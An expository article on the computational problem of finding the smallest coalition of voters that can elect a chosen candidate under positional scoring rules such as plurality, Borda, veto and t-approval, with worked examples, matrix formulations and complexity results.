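# Computing the minimum number of manipulators needed to elect a chosen candidate under a scoring rule

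## What does it mean to ask how many manipulators an election needs?

Coalitional manipulation is the branch of voting theory that deals with voters who coordinate their ballots to elect a chosen candidate. The counting version of the problem is to find the size of the smallest group that can succeed, given everyone else's ballots. That number depends on the voting rule. This section concerns positional scoring rules, under which each ballot gives a fixed number of points to each rank and the candidate with the most points wins. Researchers in computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science that formed in the early 2000s, have studied both how large this number is and how hard it is to compute.

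Interest in the question goes back to a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It covers any rule that picks a single winner from three or more candidates and under which every candidate can win. Every such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins, or open to manipulation, meaning that in some election some voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that a rule open to manipulation in principle might still be safe in practice if finding the right false ballot took too much computation. Their example was a version of the Copeland method with a tie-break of the kind that chess federations used. For plurality and Borda, they gave a quick procedure that finds a winning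 ballot for a single manipulator whenever one exists, so any computational protection there would have to come from the difficulty of coordinating several ballots. Many researchers now doubt that such difficulty deters anyone, but Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, points out that the computation also has a benign use in testing how robust an election result is.

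### Scoring rules and one small election

The coalition wants to elect candidate p over m−1 rivals. Each voter submits a ballot ranking all m candidates without ties. A scoring vector is a list of numbers s1 ≥ s2 ≥ ... ≥ sm. A ballot gives s1 points to the candidate in first place, s2 to the one in second, and so on. A candidate's score is the sum of these points over all ballots.

Plurality has the vector (1, 0, ..., 0). Veto has (1, ..., 1, 0), so a ballot amounts to a vote against one candidate. Under t-approval the top t ranks earn one point each, so plurality is the case t = 1 and veto is the case t = m−1. The Borda rule has (m−1, m−2, ..., 0), so a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below them. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed it in 1770, and Slovenia uses it in parliamentary elections. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick wrote the vector as m, m−1, ..., 1, which is equivalent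 because every ballot ranks every candidate, so adding a constant to all the scores raises all totals equally.

*Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) uses an example election with two voters and four candidates, a, b, c and p. Under Borda, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second, 1 to their third and 0 to their last.

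| Ballot | a | b | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c > a > b > p | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| b > c > a > p | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Candidate c wins, and both voters rank p last. A rival's lead is its score minus p's score before any manipulator votes, so the leads here are 3, 4 and 5. A coalition that wants p elected has to make up all three leads.

### The decision problem and the minimisation problem

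Write S(x) for the score of candidate x from the truthful voters, meaning the voters whose ballots are already fixed. The manipulators are the cooperating voters who have still to write theirs. The decision problem, unweighted coalitional manipulation or UCM, takes as its input a scoring vector, the truthful ballots, the candidate p and a whole number k. The answer is yes if there are k ballots, giving M(x) points to each candidate x, such that

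S(p) + M(p) ≥ S(c) + M(c) for every rival c.

The minimisation problem has the same input without k, and the task is to find the minimum coalition size, k*, which is the smallest k for which the answer is yes.

Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009) defined the minimisation problem in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem* and named it constructive coalitional unweighted optimisation. "Constructive" means that the aim is to elect a candidate rather than keep one out. Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia (2010), in *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation*, credited them with the problem and shortened the name to unweighted coalitional optimisation (UCO).

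Neither definition refers to the manipulators' true preferences, so sincere supporters of p who happened to rank the rivals in a way that lets p win would count as a coalition, just as liars would. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, concede that the term "manipulation" is debatable but keep it because it is used in the literature.

In the small election, one manipulator is too few, since p would reach at most 3 points while b and c already have more. Two manipulators can cast the ballots p > b > a > c and p > a > c > b, which together give 6 points to p, 3 to a, 2 to b and 1 to c. All four candidates then finish on 6 points, so k* = 2 if a tie counts as a win for p.

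Both ballots put p first, which never hurts p's chances. Suppose p wins with some set of ballots, one of which ranks p in place j > 1. If we move p to the top of that ballot and slide everyone who was above p down one place, p receives s1 instead of sj, which is at least as much. The candidates who slid down receive the same or less, because the scores never increase from one rank to the next, and the candidates below place j keep their scores. So p still wins. Repeating this on every ballot gives a successful coalition of the same size in which everybody ranks p first. The final score of p is then S(p) + k·s1, and the manipulators only have to decide how to order the rivals.

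### What the standard assumptions do to the answer

The problem assumes that the manipulators know the truthful ballots. Under a scoring rule they need only the m candidates' total scores, but even that is a lot to know before the count, and Brandt and colleagues regard it as a strong assumption that is at best roughly true. The usual defence, which Davies and colleagues repeat, is that uncertainty can only make the manipulators' computation harder. That is a reasonable defence for a proof of hardness but a weaker one for the minimum number itself. A coalition that cannot tell which of several sets of truthful ballots it faces needs at least the largest of the corresponding minimums. It may need more, because one set of manipulating ballots has to work against all of them.

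Votes here are unweighted. In a weighted election, a voter of weight w counts as w voters who cast identical ballots, as in companies where votes go with shares. Requiring identical ballots can make manipulation harder. In the small election, a single manipulator of weight 2 would give p the required 6 points but would also have to give 4 points to a rival, and any rival who received 4 would pass p. Two separate manipulators can elect p by casting different ballots.

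Manipulators join the electorate and do not replace anybody in it. Xia separates UCO from two neighbouring problems in which existing voters change their ballots. The margin of victory is the smallest number of changed ballots that changes the winner. The minimum manipulation coalition size is the same, except that everyone who changes must prefer the new winner to the old one. A changed ballot both removes points from the rivals and adds points to p, so it tends to be worth more than an added one. If the first voter in the small election switched from c > a > b > p to p > a > c > b, all four candidates would tie on 3 points, and one changed ballot would do the work of two added ones. (That voter ranks p last and has no reason to oblige.)

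Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, also count added ballots, but theirs are extra copies of a single voter's truthful ballot. They ask how many copies guarantee a result at least as good for that voter as the voter's best lie. Under Borda the worst case is m−2 copies, however large the electorate, while under plurality it grows to about half the number of voters. They also prove a quantitative extension of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, showing that no rule that treats all voters alike and lets every candidate win can guarantee a figure below m−2 for all electorate sizes. Their count measures how much one lie is worth to one voter, so it differs from k*, the size of the coalition needed to elect a particular candidate given particular totals.

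Ties matter more than one might expect. In the co-winner version p succeeds by sharing the top score, and this is how Xia and colleagues define UCO. Zuckerman and colleagues let ties go against p, so that p must be the unique winner. With two manipulators in the small election the three rivals end up with 18 points between them under Borda, an average of 6, so at least one of them reaches p's 6 points and a unique win is impossible. Three manipulators can manage it. The same two truthful ballots give quite different answers under other scoring vectors:

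| Rule | Scores for ranks 1–4 | Truthful totals of a, b, c, p | k* if ties go for p | k* if ties go against p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 4, 5, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Veto | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 6 | 9 |

If s1 > s2, the two conventions differ by at most one manipulator, because one more ballot with p on top puts p strictly ahead of everyone it was tied with. If s1 = s2, one more ballot may not separate p from every rival, and the difference can be as large as m−1, as the table shows for veto. From here on, a tie counts as a win for p, except where a result concerns unique winners.

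### Why the minimum is a threshold, and why it is finite

If k manipulators can make p win, so can k+1. Zuckerman and colleagues prove this for every scoring rule by having the extra manipulator rank p first and the rivals in any order, so that p gains s1 and no rival gains more than s1. The answer to the decision problem is therefore no for every k below the minimum, k*, and yes for every k from k* upwards.

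This needs a proof because it fails for some other voting rules. Under the Copeland rule, a candidate's score is the number of head-to-head contests won minus the number lost. Zuckerman and colleagues construct an election with six voters and candidates p, 1, 2 and 3, in which p wins outright and 1 and 2 tie head-to-head. A seventh voter must rank either 1 above 2 or 2 above 1. Whichever one they rank higher wins that contest and ties p's score, so p loses if ties are broken against p. With no added voters p wins, with one p cannot win, and with two p can win again, because the second can reverse the first's ballot. For such a rule, the minimum number of manipulators is much less informative, because a larger number may not be enough.

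The minimum also exists for every scoring vector whose scores are not all equal. Number the rivals 1 to m−1 and let m−1 manipulators all rank p first. The first of them continues with the rivals in the order 1, 2, ..., m−1, the next with 2, 3, ..., m−1, 1, and so on around the circle. With four candidates the ballots are p > a > b > c, p > b > c > a and p > c > a > b. Over the whole round each rival occupies each of the ranks 2 to m exactly once and collects s2 + s3 + ... + sm points, while p collects (m−1)·s1. So p gains on every rival at once by

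D = (s1 − s2) + (s1 − s3) + ... + (s1 − sm),

which is positive because s1 > sm. Under Borda the terms are 1, 2, ..., m−1, and the gain is D = m(m−1)/2 points. Enough rounds will wipe out any lead. In the small election D = 6 and the largest lead is 5, so a single round of three ballots elects p, with 9 points against 6, 7 and 8.

The argument also gives bounds on k*. Let L > 0 be the largest lead. Each manipulator can reduce a lead by at most s1 − sm, so k* is at least L/(s1 − sm). Rotation shows that k* is at most (m−1)⌈L/D⌉. For Borda, the lower bound is L/(m−1) and the upper bound is less than 2L/m + (m−1), so for a large lead the two bounds differ by a factor of about two. For an arbitrary scoring vector, they can be much further apart. Each of the N truthful voters adds at most s1 − sm to a lead, and D is at least s1 − sm, so N rounds always suffice for a tie and one more makes p the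 only winner. This gives the bound of (N+1)(m−1) manipulators from Zuckerman and colleagues.

The threshold and the bound reduce the minimisation problem to a short series of yes/no tests. One can try k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, or halve the remaining range each time. With 1,000 truthful voters and 10 candidates, k* lies between 0 and 9,009, and halving finds it in at most 14 tests. Conversely, given k*, one can answer the decision problem for any k by comparing k with k*. The two problems are therefore equally difficult, up to the small number of repeated tests.

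### The vocabulary of difficulty

An algorithm is polynomial if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes/no problems that have such an algorithm, and computer scientists usually take "can be solved quickly" to mean "is in P".

NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every yes has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. UCM is in NP for any scoring rule, because the list of manipulators' ballots serves as the proof and checking it takes only addition. A huge k causes no trouble, since the answer is always yes when k exceeds (N+1)(m−1). A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to translate one known NP-complete problem into it in polynomial time, which is called a reduction.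 A polynomial algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most researchers believe that none exists, but this is unproven. UCO's answer is a number, not a yes or no, so it can be called NP-hard but not NP-complete.

Hardness can depend on seemingly minor details, such as how ties are broken. For a single Borda manipulator, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the winner is drawn at random from the tied candidates. Brandt and colleagues report that it becomes NP-hard if the winner is instead the tied candidate ranked highest on a randomly drawn ballot.

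Some NP-complete problems are hard only because their inputs can contain enormous numbers, which take few digits to write down. Manipulating veto with weighted voters is one of these, even with three candidates. Two rivals can lead p by margins that force the manipulators to split their total weight evenly between vetoing one and vetoing the other. Splitting a list of whole numbers into two halves of equal sum is a classic NP-complete problem, but a simple table-filling method solves it when the numbers are small. A strongly NP-complete problem stays NP-complete even when all its numbers are small. With unweighted votes, the totals in a Borda election are at most N(m−1), and the ballots take more than that many symbols to write out. A hardness proof for Borda therefore cannot rely on large numbers, so Davies and colleagues start their proof for two manipulators from a strongly NP-complete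 problem.

A fixed-parameter algorithm can still be useful when a problem is NP-hard. Its running time is f(t) times a polynomial in the length of the input, where t is a chosen parameter, such as the number of candidates, and f may grow arbitrarily fast. When t is small, the algorithm can therefore handle long inputs. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) credits Yang with such an algorithm for Borda elections with two manipulators. Its parameter is the single-peaked width, which measures how far the ballots are from fitting an arrangement of the candidates along a line, such as left to right in politics.

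An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and always finds a coalition that succeeds. The coalition may not be the smallest, but there is a proved limit on how much larger it can be. The limit can be a factor. For maximin, which scores each candidate by its worst head-to-head result, Zuckerman and colleagues give an algorithm that uses at most twice the minimum number of manipulators. For scoring rules, the limit is usually stated as an additive error, the number of manipulators beyond k* that the algorithm may use. If k* is 500, an additive error of one allows 501 manipulators and a factor of two allows 1,000.

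## How does the question become one of filling a matrix with scores?

With p first on every manipulator's ballot, only the order of the rivals is still open. Number the rivals c1, c2, ..., c(m−1). Rival ci does not beat p as long as its truthful score S(ci) plus the points it gets from the manipulators comes to at most S(p) + k·s1. The manipulators can therefore afford to give it at most

g(i) = S(p) + k·s1 − S(ci)

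points. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation*, named this number the gap of the rival. It equals k·s1 minus the rival's lead, so each additional manipulator raises every gap by s1.

In the small election from the previous section, a, b and c now become c1, c2 and c3, with Borda scores 3, 4 and 5, and p has 0. The gaps are:

| Manipulators | Final score of p | Gap of c1 | Gap of c2 | Gap of c3 |
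|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The negative gaps rule out a single manipulator, since no Borda ballot gives negative points. The same reasoning applies to any other scoring vector once we subtract sm from all the scores, so that last place earns 0. This subtraction doesn't change any result. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016) point out in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* that multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't either.

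If p must win outright and the scores are whole numbers, every gap shrinks by one point. Yang and Guo (2013) require an outright win in *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems*.

### Why the truthful ballots drop out

Deciding UCM now means checking whether k ballots with p on top can share out the scores s2, ..., sm so that no rival gets more than its gap. The truthful ballots affect the answer only through the gaps, so two elections with the same scoring vector, k and gaps have the same answer, even if one has three truthful voters and the other has three million. Keller, Hassidim and Hazon (2017), in *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules*, therefore take the candidates' total scores as input instead of the truthful ballots.

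Under Borda, truthful ballots can produce practically any gaps. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's*, use a pair of ballots that moves one candidate relative to the others. With candidates c1, c2 and p and an extra candidate d, the pair is c1 > d > c2 > p and p > c2 > c1 > d. Together they give 4 points to c1, 3 each to c2 and p, and 2 to d. The lead of c1 over p grows by one, the lead of c2 over p stays the same, and d falls behind. Repeating such pairs can give all the candidates except d any whole-number differences in score. So we cannot rely on the gaps having a convenient form when searching for manipulating ballots.

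### The score matrix

Put the manipulators' ballots in a table with one row per manipulator and one column per candidate, and enter in each cell the points that the manipulator gives to the candidate. This is the score matrix, or "manipulation matrix" in much of the literature. The column of p contains s1 in every row, so we can leave it out and keep a table of k rows and m−1 columns. The k manipulators can elect p exactly when we can fill the table so that

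- each row contains each of the scores s2, ..., sm once, and
- the column of each rival ci adds up to at most g(i).

For two manipulators in the small election, the ballots from the previous section give this matrix:

| Ballot | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p > c2 > c1 > c3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| p > c1 > c3 > c2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Column sum | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gap | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two requirements can conflict, because a large score that fits under one rival's gap may already be used elsewhere in the same row. Trying every matrix is feasible only for the smallest cases, since five manipulators and ten candidates allow (9!)^5 matrices, more than 10^27.

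The coalition has k copies of each of the scores s2, ..., sm to hand out, and every rival must receive exactly k scores, one from each ballot. A relaxed score matrix meets these two conditions and keeps every column's total within its gap, but a row may repeat one score and lack another.

A relaxed matrix is easier to fill because we can put each score wherever there is room. In the small election, the stock for two manipulators is 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0. Rival c1 has the most room, 3 points, so it gets a 2. Rival c2 has room for 2 points, so it gets the other 2. Rivals c1 and c3 now have room for one point each, so they get the 1s, and the 0s go to c2 and c3.

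| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Column sum | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All the columns fit, but neither row is a ballot. The first would rank c1 and c2 both second and nobody last.

The remaining task is a kind of packing problem, with k(m−1) items to put into m−1 boxes. The box for ci must hold exactly k items with a total size of at most g(i). In their 2010 paper, Davies and colleagues compare this with bin packing, where all boxes have the same capacity and may hold any number of items. They find a closer match in scheduling, where jobs that each take one unit of time run on k processors. Each rival corresponds to a time step, and the rival's gap is the memory available during that step. They took the idea for a heuristic from scheduling. It fills the matrix in no particular row order and is described in a later section.

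### From a relaxed matrix to real ballots

Relaxing the rows is useful because the conversion theorem guarantees that the result can always be turned back into ballots. Davies, Katsirelos, Narodytska and Walsh first proved the theorem in 2010 for the Borda rule, and their 2014 paper with Xia gives the same argument in more detail.

**Theorem.** For every relaxed score matrix with k rows there is a score matrix with k rows and the same column sums.

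The proof makes the ballots one at a time using a bipartite graph, which is a set of points in two groups with lines, called edges, running only from one group to the other.

The first group has one point for each rank from 2 to m, and the second has one point for each rival. Each cell of the relaxed matrix that is in the column of ci and contains the score for rank j becomes an edge between rank j and ci, so a score that appears three times in a column gives three edges. Each rank has exactly k edges because the stock contains k copies of its score, and each rival has exactly k edges because its column has k cells.

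A ballot is a perfect matching, meaning a selection of m−1 of these edges that uses each rank once and each rival once. Hall proved in 1935 that a perfect matching exists if and only if every set U of ranks has edges to at least |U| rivals. This requirement on the sets U is called Hall's condition.

To check it, take any set U of ranks and let R be the set of rivals they have edges to. Each rank has k edges, so k·|U| edges leave U, and all of them end in R. The rivals in R have k·|R| edges in total. Hence k·|U| ≤ k·|R|, so R is at least as large as U, and a perfect matching exists.

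Make the first ballot from this matching and delete its edges. Every rank and every rival has lost exactly one edge, so each now has k−1, and the same argument gives a second matching, then a third, and so on until the k-th ballot uses up the last edges. No score has ever left its column. Each rival ends up with exactly the scores it had in the relaxed matrix, in a different order, and the column sums are unchanged. ∎

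In the small election, the columns {2, 1}, {2, 0} and {1, 0} give six edges. Score 2 has edges to c1 and c2, score 1 to c1 and c3, and score 0 to c2 and c3. One perfect matching is 2–c2, 1–c1, 0–c3, which is the ballot p > c2 > c1 > c3. The other three edges, 2–c1, 1–c3 and 0–c2, form the ballot p > c1 > c3 > c2.

The argument works for any scoring vector, not only Borda's, because the graph records only which rank each cell came from. If several ranks have the same score, we can assign those ranks to the cells with that score in any way that uses each rank k times. Keller and colleagues rely on the theorem for all scoring vectors, and Hemaspaandra and Schnoor use the same step, again with Hall's theorem, for vectors with only a few different scores. The manipulators must have equal weights, however. If one counted double, moving a score between that manipulator's row and another row in the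 same column would change the column's sum.

The proof doubles as an algorithm:

1. Label every cell of the relaxed matrix with a rank, so that each rank from 2 to m occurs k times.
2. Draw the graph of ranks and rivals, with one edge per cell.
3. Find a perfect matching.
4. Write a ballot with p first and each rival at the rank the matching gives it.
5. Delete the edges just used, and go back to step 3 until none are left.

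In step 3, picking edges one by one can leave a score unassigned even though a matching exists. If we start the small election by giving 2 to c1 and 0 to c3, we cannot assign 1, because its only edges lead to those two rivals. The standard remedy is to reassign scores along a chain. Here, 1 goes to c3 and 0 moves to c2, which completes the matching. Each repair requires one search through the graph, and a matching needs at most m−1 repairs. With 10 candidates and 100 manipulators, the whole conversion takes at most 900 searches of a graph with at most 81 different edges.

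If k is much larger than m, one matching can serve for several identical ballots, up to the smallest number of copies left of any of its edges. Each such round uses up at least one pairing of a rank with a rival, so there are at most (m−1)² rounds. With ten candidates, even a million manipulators need at most 81 different ballots.

### Counting ranks instead of filling cells

Since the order within a column is irrelevant, we can record the columns more briefly. Let x(i,j) be the number of manipulators who rank rival ci in place j. The numbers x(i,j) form the count matrix, which has one row per rival and one column per rank. Yang and Guo call the task of completing it "Filling Magic Matrix". The count matrix for the small election is:

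| | 2nd (2 points) | 3rd (1 point) | 4th (0 points) | Points received | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| c2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to k because each manipulator ranks each rival once, and every column adds up to k because each manipulator fills each place once. Conversely, any table of non-negative whole numbers with these sums comes from real ballots. Writing x(i,j) copies of sj in the column of ci gives a relaxed score matrix, which the theorem converts into ballots. Yang and Guo reach the same conclusion with their own procedure, which switches candidates between partly written ballots.

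This turns the minimisation problem into an integer program, a problem of minimising a linear expression in whole-number unknowns that obey linear equations and inequalities. For any scoring vector, it reads:

Minimise k, subject to

- x(i,2) + x(i,3) + ... + x(i,m) = k for every rival ci,
- x(1,j) + x(2,j) + ... + x(m−1,j) = k for every rank j from 2 to m,
- s2·x(i,2) + s3·x(i,3) + ... + sm·x(i,m) ≤ S(p) + k·s1 − S(ci) for every rival ci,
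- k and all the x(i,j) are whole numbers and at least 0.

The right-hand side of the third line is the gap. It is linear in k, so k can be an unknown like the others. If k is fixed, the program has nothing to minimise and only solves the decision problem. Keller and colleagues also use a version that fixes k and minimises the highest final score among the rivals. In that version, p wins if this score is at most S(p) + k·s1.

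The size of the program depends only on the number of candidates. With ten candidates, it has 82 unknowns and 27 linear constraints. A more obvious program would have one unknown for each ballot a manipulator might cast, or 9! = 362,880 unknowns if every manipulator ranks p first.

### A condition that every solution must meet

In the small election, the third line of the program consists of three inequalities:

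- 2·x(1,2) + x(1,3) ≤ 3k − 3
- 2·x(2,2) + x(2,3) ≤ 3k − 4
- 2·x(3,2) + x(3,3) ≤ 3k − 5

Adding the inequalities gives 2k + k on the left, because the k manipulators fill k second places and k third places, and 9k − 12 on the right. So 3k ≤ 9k − 12, and k must be at least 2. This proves, without any search, that the two-ballot coalition is the smallest possible.

The same reasoning works for any group of rivals. Take any j of them. On each manipulator's ballot they occupy j different places, so together they receive at least the sum of the j lowest scores. Over k ballots they receive at least k times that sum, and they may not receive more than their gaps allow. For a given j, the strictest case is the group with the j smallest gaps. If p can win with k manipulators, then for every j from 1 to m−1

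(sum of the j smallest gaps) ≥ k·(sum of the j lowest scores).

For Borda, the j lowest scores are 0, 1, ..., j−1, so the right-hand side is k·j(j−1)/2. Davies and colleagues stated the case where the group contains all the rivals, and Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger stated the condition for every j in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*. In the small election with k = 2, the sorted gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and their partial sums of 1, 3 and 6 meet the required amounts of 0, 2 and 6.

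Rearranging the condition gives a lower bound on the coalition that one can work out by hand. Each gap is k·s1 minus a lead, so for every j

k ≥ (sum of the j largest leads) / ((s1 − sm) + (s1 − s(m−1)) + ... + (s1 − s(m−j+1))).

For j = 1 this is the bound L/(s1 − sm) from the previous section. For j = m−1 the denominator is D, the total number of points that p gains on its rivals with each ballot. In the small election the bounds are 5/3, 9/5 and 12/6, the largest of which is 2.

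Considering larger groups of rivals can show that more manipulators are needed than considering each rival alone. In a Borda example from the 2010 paper, four truthful voters cast the ballots c1 > c2 > c3 > c4 > p, c2 > c3 > c4 > c1 > p, and so on, rotating the rivals each time. Each rival has 10 points and p has none. A manipulator can cut any single lead by at most 4, so three manipulators might seem to be enough. They would bring p to 12 points, so each rival could receive at most 2 more without overtaking p, or 8 in total. But three Borda ballots must give the rivals 18 points. Four manipulators are necessary, and they are enough.

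Sometimes there are too few manipulators even though no gap is negative and the gaps sum to at least the number of points the ballots must give the rivals. Suppose that two voters cast c1 > c2 > p > c3, one casts c1 > c2 > c3 > p and one casts c2 > p > c1 > c3. The scores are 10, 9 and 1 for the rivals and 4 for p. With two manipulators the gaps are 0, 1 and 9, which sum to 10, and the two ballots must give the rivals only 6 points. But c1 and c2 can take only 1 point between them, and the two ballots must give them at least 2. So k* is at least 3, and three ballots p > c3 > c2 > c1 elect p.

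### Meeting the condition may not be enough

The partial-sum condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose three voters cast c1 > c2 > p > c3, c2 > c3 > p > c1 and c3 > c1 > p > c2. Each rival has 5 points and p has 3. One manipulator would bring p to 6 and leave each rival a gap of 1. The partial sums of the gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and the required amounts are 0, 1 and 3, so the condition holds. But the manipulator has to give 2 points to one of the rivals, who then finishes with 7 and beats p, so two manipulators are necessary.

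The single manipulator would succeed with a divisible vote, one that can be split into fractions with different rankings. Giving one third of the vote to each of the rankings p > c1 > c2 > c3, p > c2 > c3 > c1 and p > c3 > c1 > c2 gives every rival one point. Keller and colleagues use the same situation with more candidates to measure how misleading fractions can be. When one manipulator faces rivals who all start level, an undivided vote must give some rival m−2 points, but a divided vote can hold every rival to half of that. *The Geometry of Coalition Power* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes the reachable totals for any scoring rule, and it follows that the partial-sum condition is also sufficient for divisible votes.

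For two Borda manipulators, Betzler and colleagues prove that a stronger version of the condition is enough. The necessary condition asks that the j smallest gaps add up to at least j(j−1). If they add up to at least 1.5·j(j−1) for every j, two manipulators always succeed. The first manipulator ranks the rivals in decreasing order of gap, so that with n rivals numbered from the smallest gap up, ci gets i−1 points. The second manipulator needs somebody who can take the highest remaining score, n−1, and ci can do so if its gap is at least n+i−2. If no rival qualified, all the gaps together would come to less than

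(n−1) + n + ... + (2n−2) = 1.5·n(n−1),

which contradicts the assumption. So some cj qualifies and takes second place on the second ballot. Rivals c(j+1), ..., cn follow in that order, and each of them ends up with the same total as cj, which their gaps also allow. The same argument then applies to the remaining rivals c1, ..., c(j−1) and the scores below.

The sums alone therefore do not determine whether p can win when they are between j(j−1) and 1.5·j(j−1). In the small election, for example, the three gaps add up to 6 and the stronger version requires 9, yet p can win.

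### Tight instances

An instance is tight at j if the j smallest gaps add up to exactly k times the sum of the j lowest scores. The small election with two manipulators is tight at j = 3, where both sides equal 6.

When the condition is tight at j, the j rivals concerned must together receive at least the amount on the right and at most the amount on the left. These are equal, so the rivals receive exactly that amount. As no rival can exceed its own gap, each of them gets exactly its gap and finishes level with p. Under Borda, they must also take the last j places on every manipulator's ballot, because any higher place would push their total over the limit. Betzler and colleagues make both observations. Tightness also means that if k manipulators are enough, k is the minimum, since with one fewer the partial-sum condition would fail at the same j.

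For the small election, this determines the ballots completely. The columns for c1, c2 and c3 must add up to exactly 3, 2 and 1, and each contains two of the scores 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0. A sum of 1 requires {1, 0} and a sum of 3 requires {2, 1}, which leaves {2, 0} for c2. The six edges of the graph then form a single loop, which splits into two matchings, one for each ballot, in only one way. The only pair of ballots that elects p is therefore p > c2 > c1 > c3 and p > c1 > c3 > c2.

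An instance can be tight at several values of j, and each one splits the Borda problem into two independent parts. The j rivals with the smallest gaps share the j lowest scores, and the other rivals share the rest. Some instances are tight at every j. For example, if 100 voters all cast c1 > c2 > c3 > p, then 100 manipulators face gaps of 0, 100 and 200, which are tight at j = 1, 2 and 3, and every manipulator has to vote p > c3 > c2 > c1. The difficulty comes from long stretches without a tight index. Betzler and colleagues show that Borda manipulation is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the longest distance between successive tight indices.

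When there are two manipulators and the instance is tight for the whole set of rivals, the problem can take the form of yet another matrix. Give the table one row for each score the first manipulator can award and one column for each score the second can award, and enter each rival in the cell for the two scores it receives. For the small election, this gives:

| First manipulator's score | Second gives 0 | Second gives 1 | Second gives 2 |
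|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | c3 | |
| 1 | | | c1 |
| 2 | c2 | | |

Each row and each column contains one rival, because each ballot uses each score once. A rival with gap g must be in a cell whose two scores add up to g, and those cells lie along a diagonal. The gaps therefore fix how many rivals each diagonal contains. Finding the ballots then means placing one mark in every row and column so that each diagonal has the required number of marks. Davies and colleagues point out that this is a known problem in discrete tomography, the reconstruction of a pattern from counts along lines, as with X-rays. The proof that two Borda manipulators are hard to coordinate is based on the same problem in a different notation.

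## For which scoring rules can the exact minimum be found quickly?

The packing problem is difficult because scores of many sizes have to fit within the rivals' gaps. For rules with only two scores, each ballot either gives a rival a point or does not, and k* can be computed from the leads with a short formula.

### Rules with two scores

Under plurality, manipulators who rank p first give the rivals no points, so the score matrix contains only zeros. Therefore, k manipulators are enough exactly when no gap is negative. Each rival's gap is k minus its lead over p, so k* is the largest lead, or 0 if no rival is ahead of p.

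*The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (Lin, 2010) uses an election in which 40 voters cast y > z > x, 35 cast x > z > y and 25 cast y > x > z, and a coalition wants to elect x. Under plurality, y has 65 points, x has 35 and z has none. So y leads x by 30, z trails x by 35, and k* = 30.

Under veto, a manipulator's ballot gives a point to everyone except the rival in last place, so it lowers that rival's lead by one and leaves the other leads unchanged. A rival with a positive lead L must therefore come last on L ballots, and since each ballot has only one last place, k* is the sum of the positive leads. In Lin's election, 40 voters veto x, 35 veto y and 25 veto z, so y leads x by 5, z leads x by 15, and k* = 20. For x to win outright, every lead must fall below zero, so Zuckerman and colleagues' version of the formula adds one to each lead before summing the positive ones,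 which gives 6 + 16 = 22. Lin's coalition has exactly 22 members, who all sincerely rank z last. If they vote sincerely, y wins, but if six of them veto y instead, x wins outright.

Under t-approval each manipulator approves p and t−1 rivals, so the coalition has to hand out k(t−1) points among the rivals. One rival can take at most one point per ballot and at most its gap in total. If no gap is negative, k manipulators therefore need

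min(k, g(1)) + min(k, g(2)) + ... + min(k, g(m−1)) ≥ k(t−1).

This is also sufficient, because we can then give each rival a number of points within its limit so that the total is k(t−1). Putting that many ones in each rival's column gives a relaxed score matrix, which we can turn into ballots using the conversion theorem. So k* is the smallest k for which no gap is negative and the inequality holds.

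The inequality simplifies. A rival that is not ahead of p can take k points, and one that is ahead can take k minus its lead. The left-hand side is therefore k(m−1) minus the sum of the positive leads, and the inequality says that k(m−t) is at least that sum. Hence k* is the larger of two numbers:

- the largest lead, and
- the sum of the positive leads divided by m−t, rounded up.

The second number is the veto formula when t = m−1. When t = 1, it never exceeds the largest lead, which is the plurality formula.

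Suppose five truthful voters use 4-approval with six candidates, and give the rivals c1 to c5 totals of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1 and p a total of 2. The rivals' leads over p are 3, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The positive leads add up to 9 and each manipulator's ballot leaves out two rivals, so k* is 9/2 rounded up, or 5. Four manipulators would have to give the rivals 12 points, but the rivals could receive only 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 without passing p. Five manipulators have to give them 15, and the rivals can receive 16.

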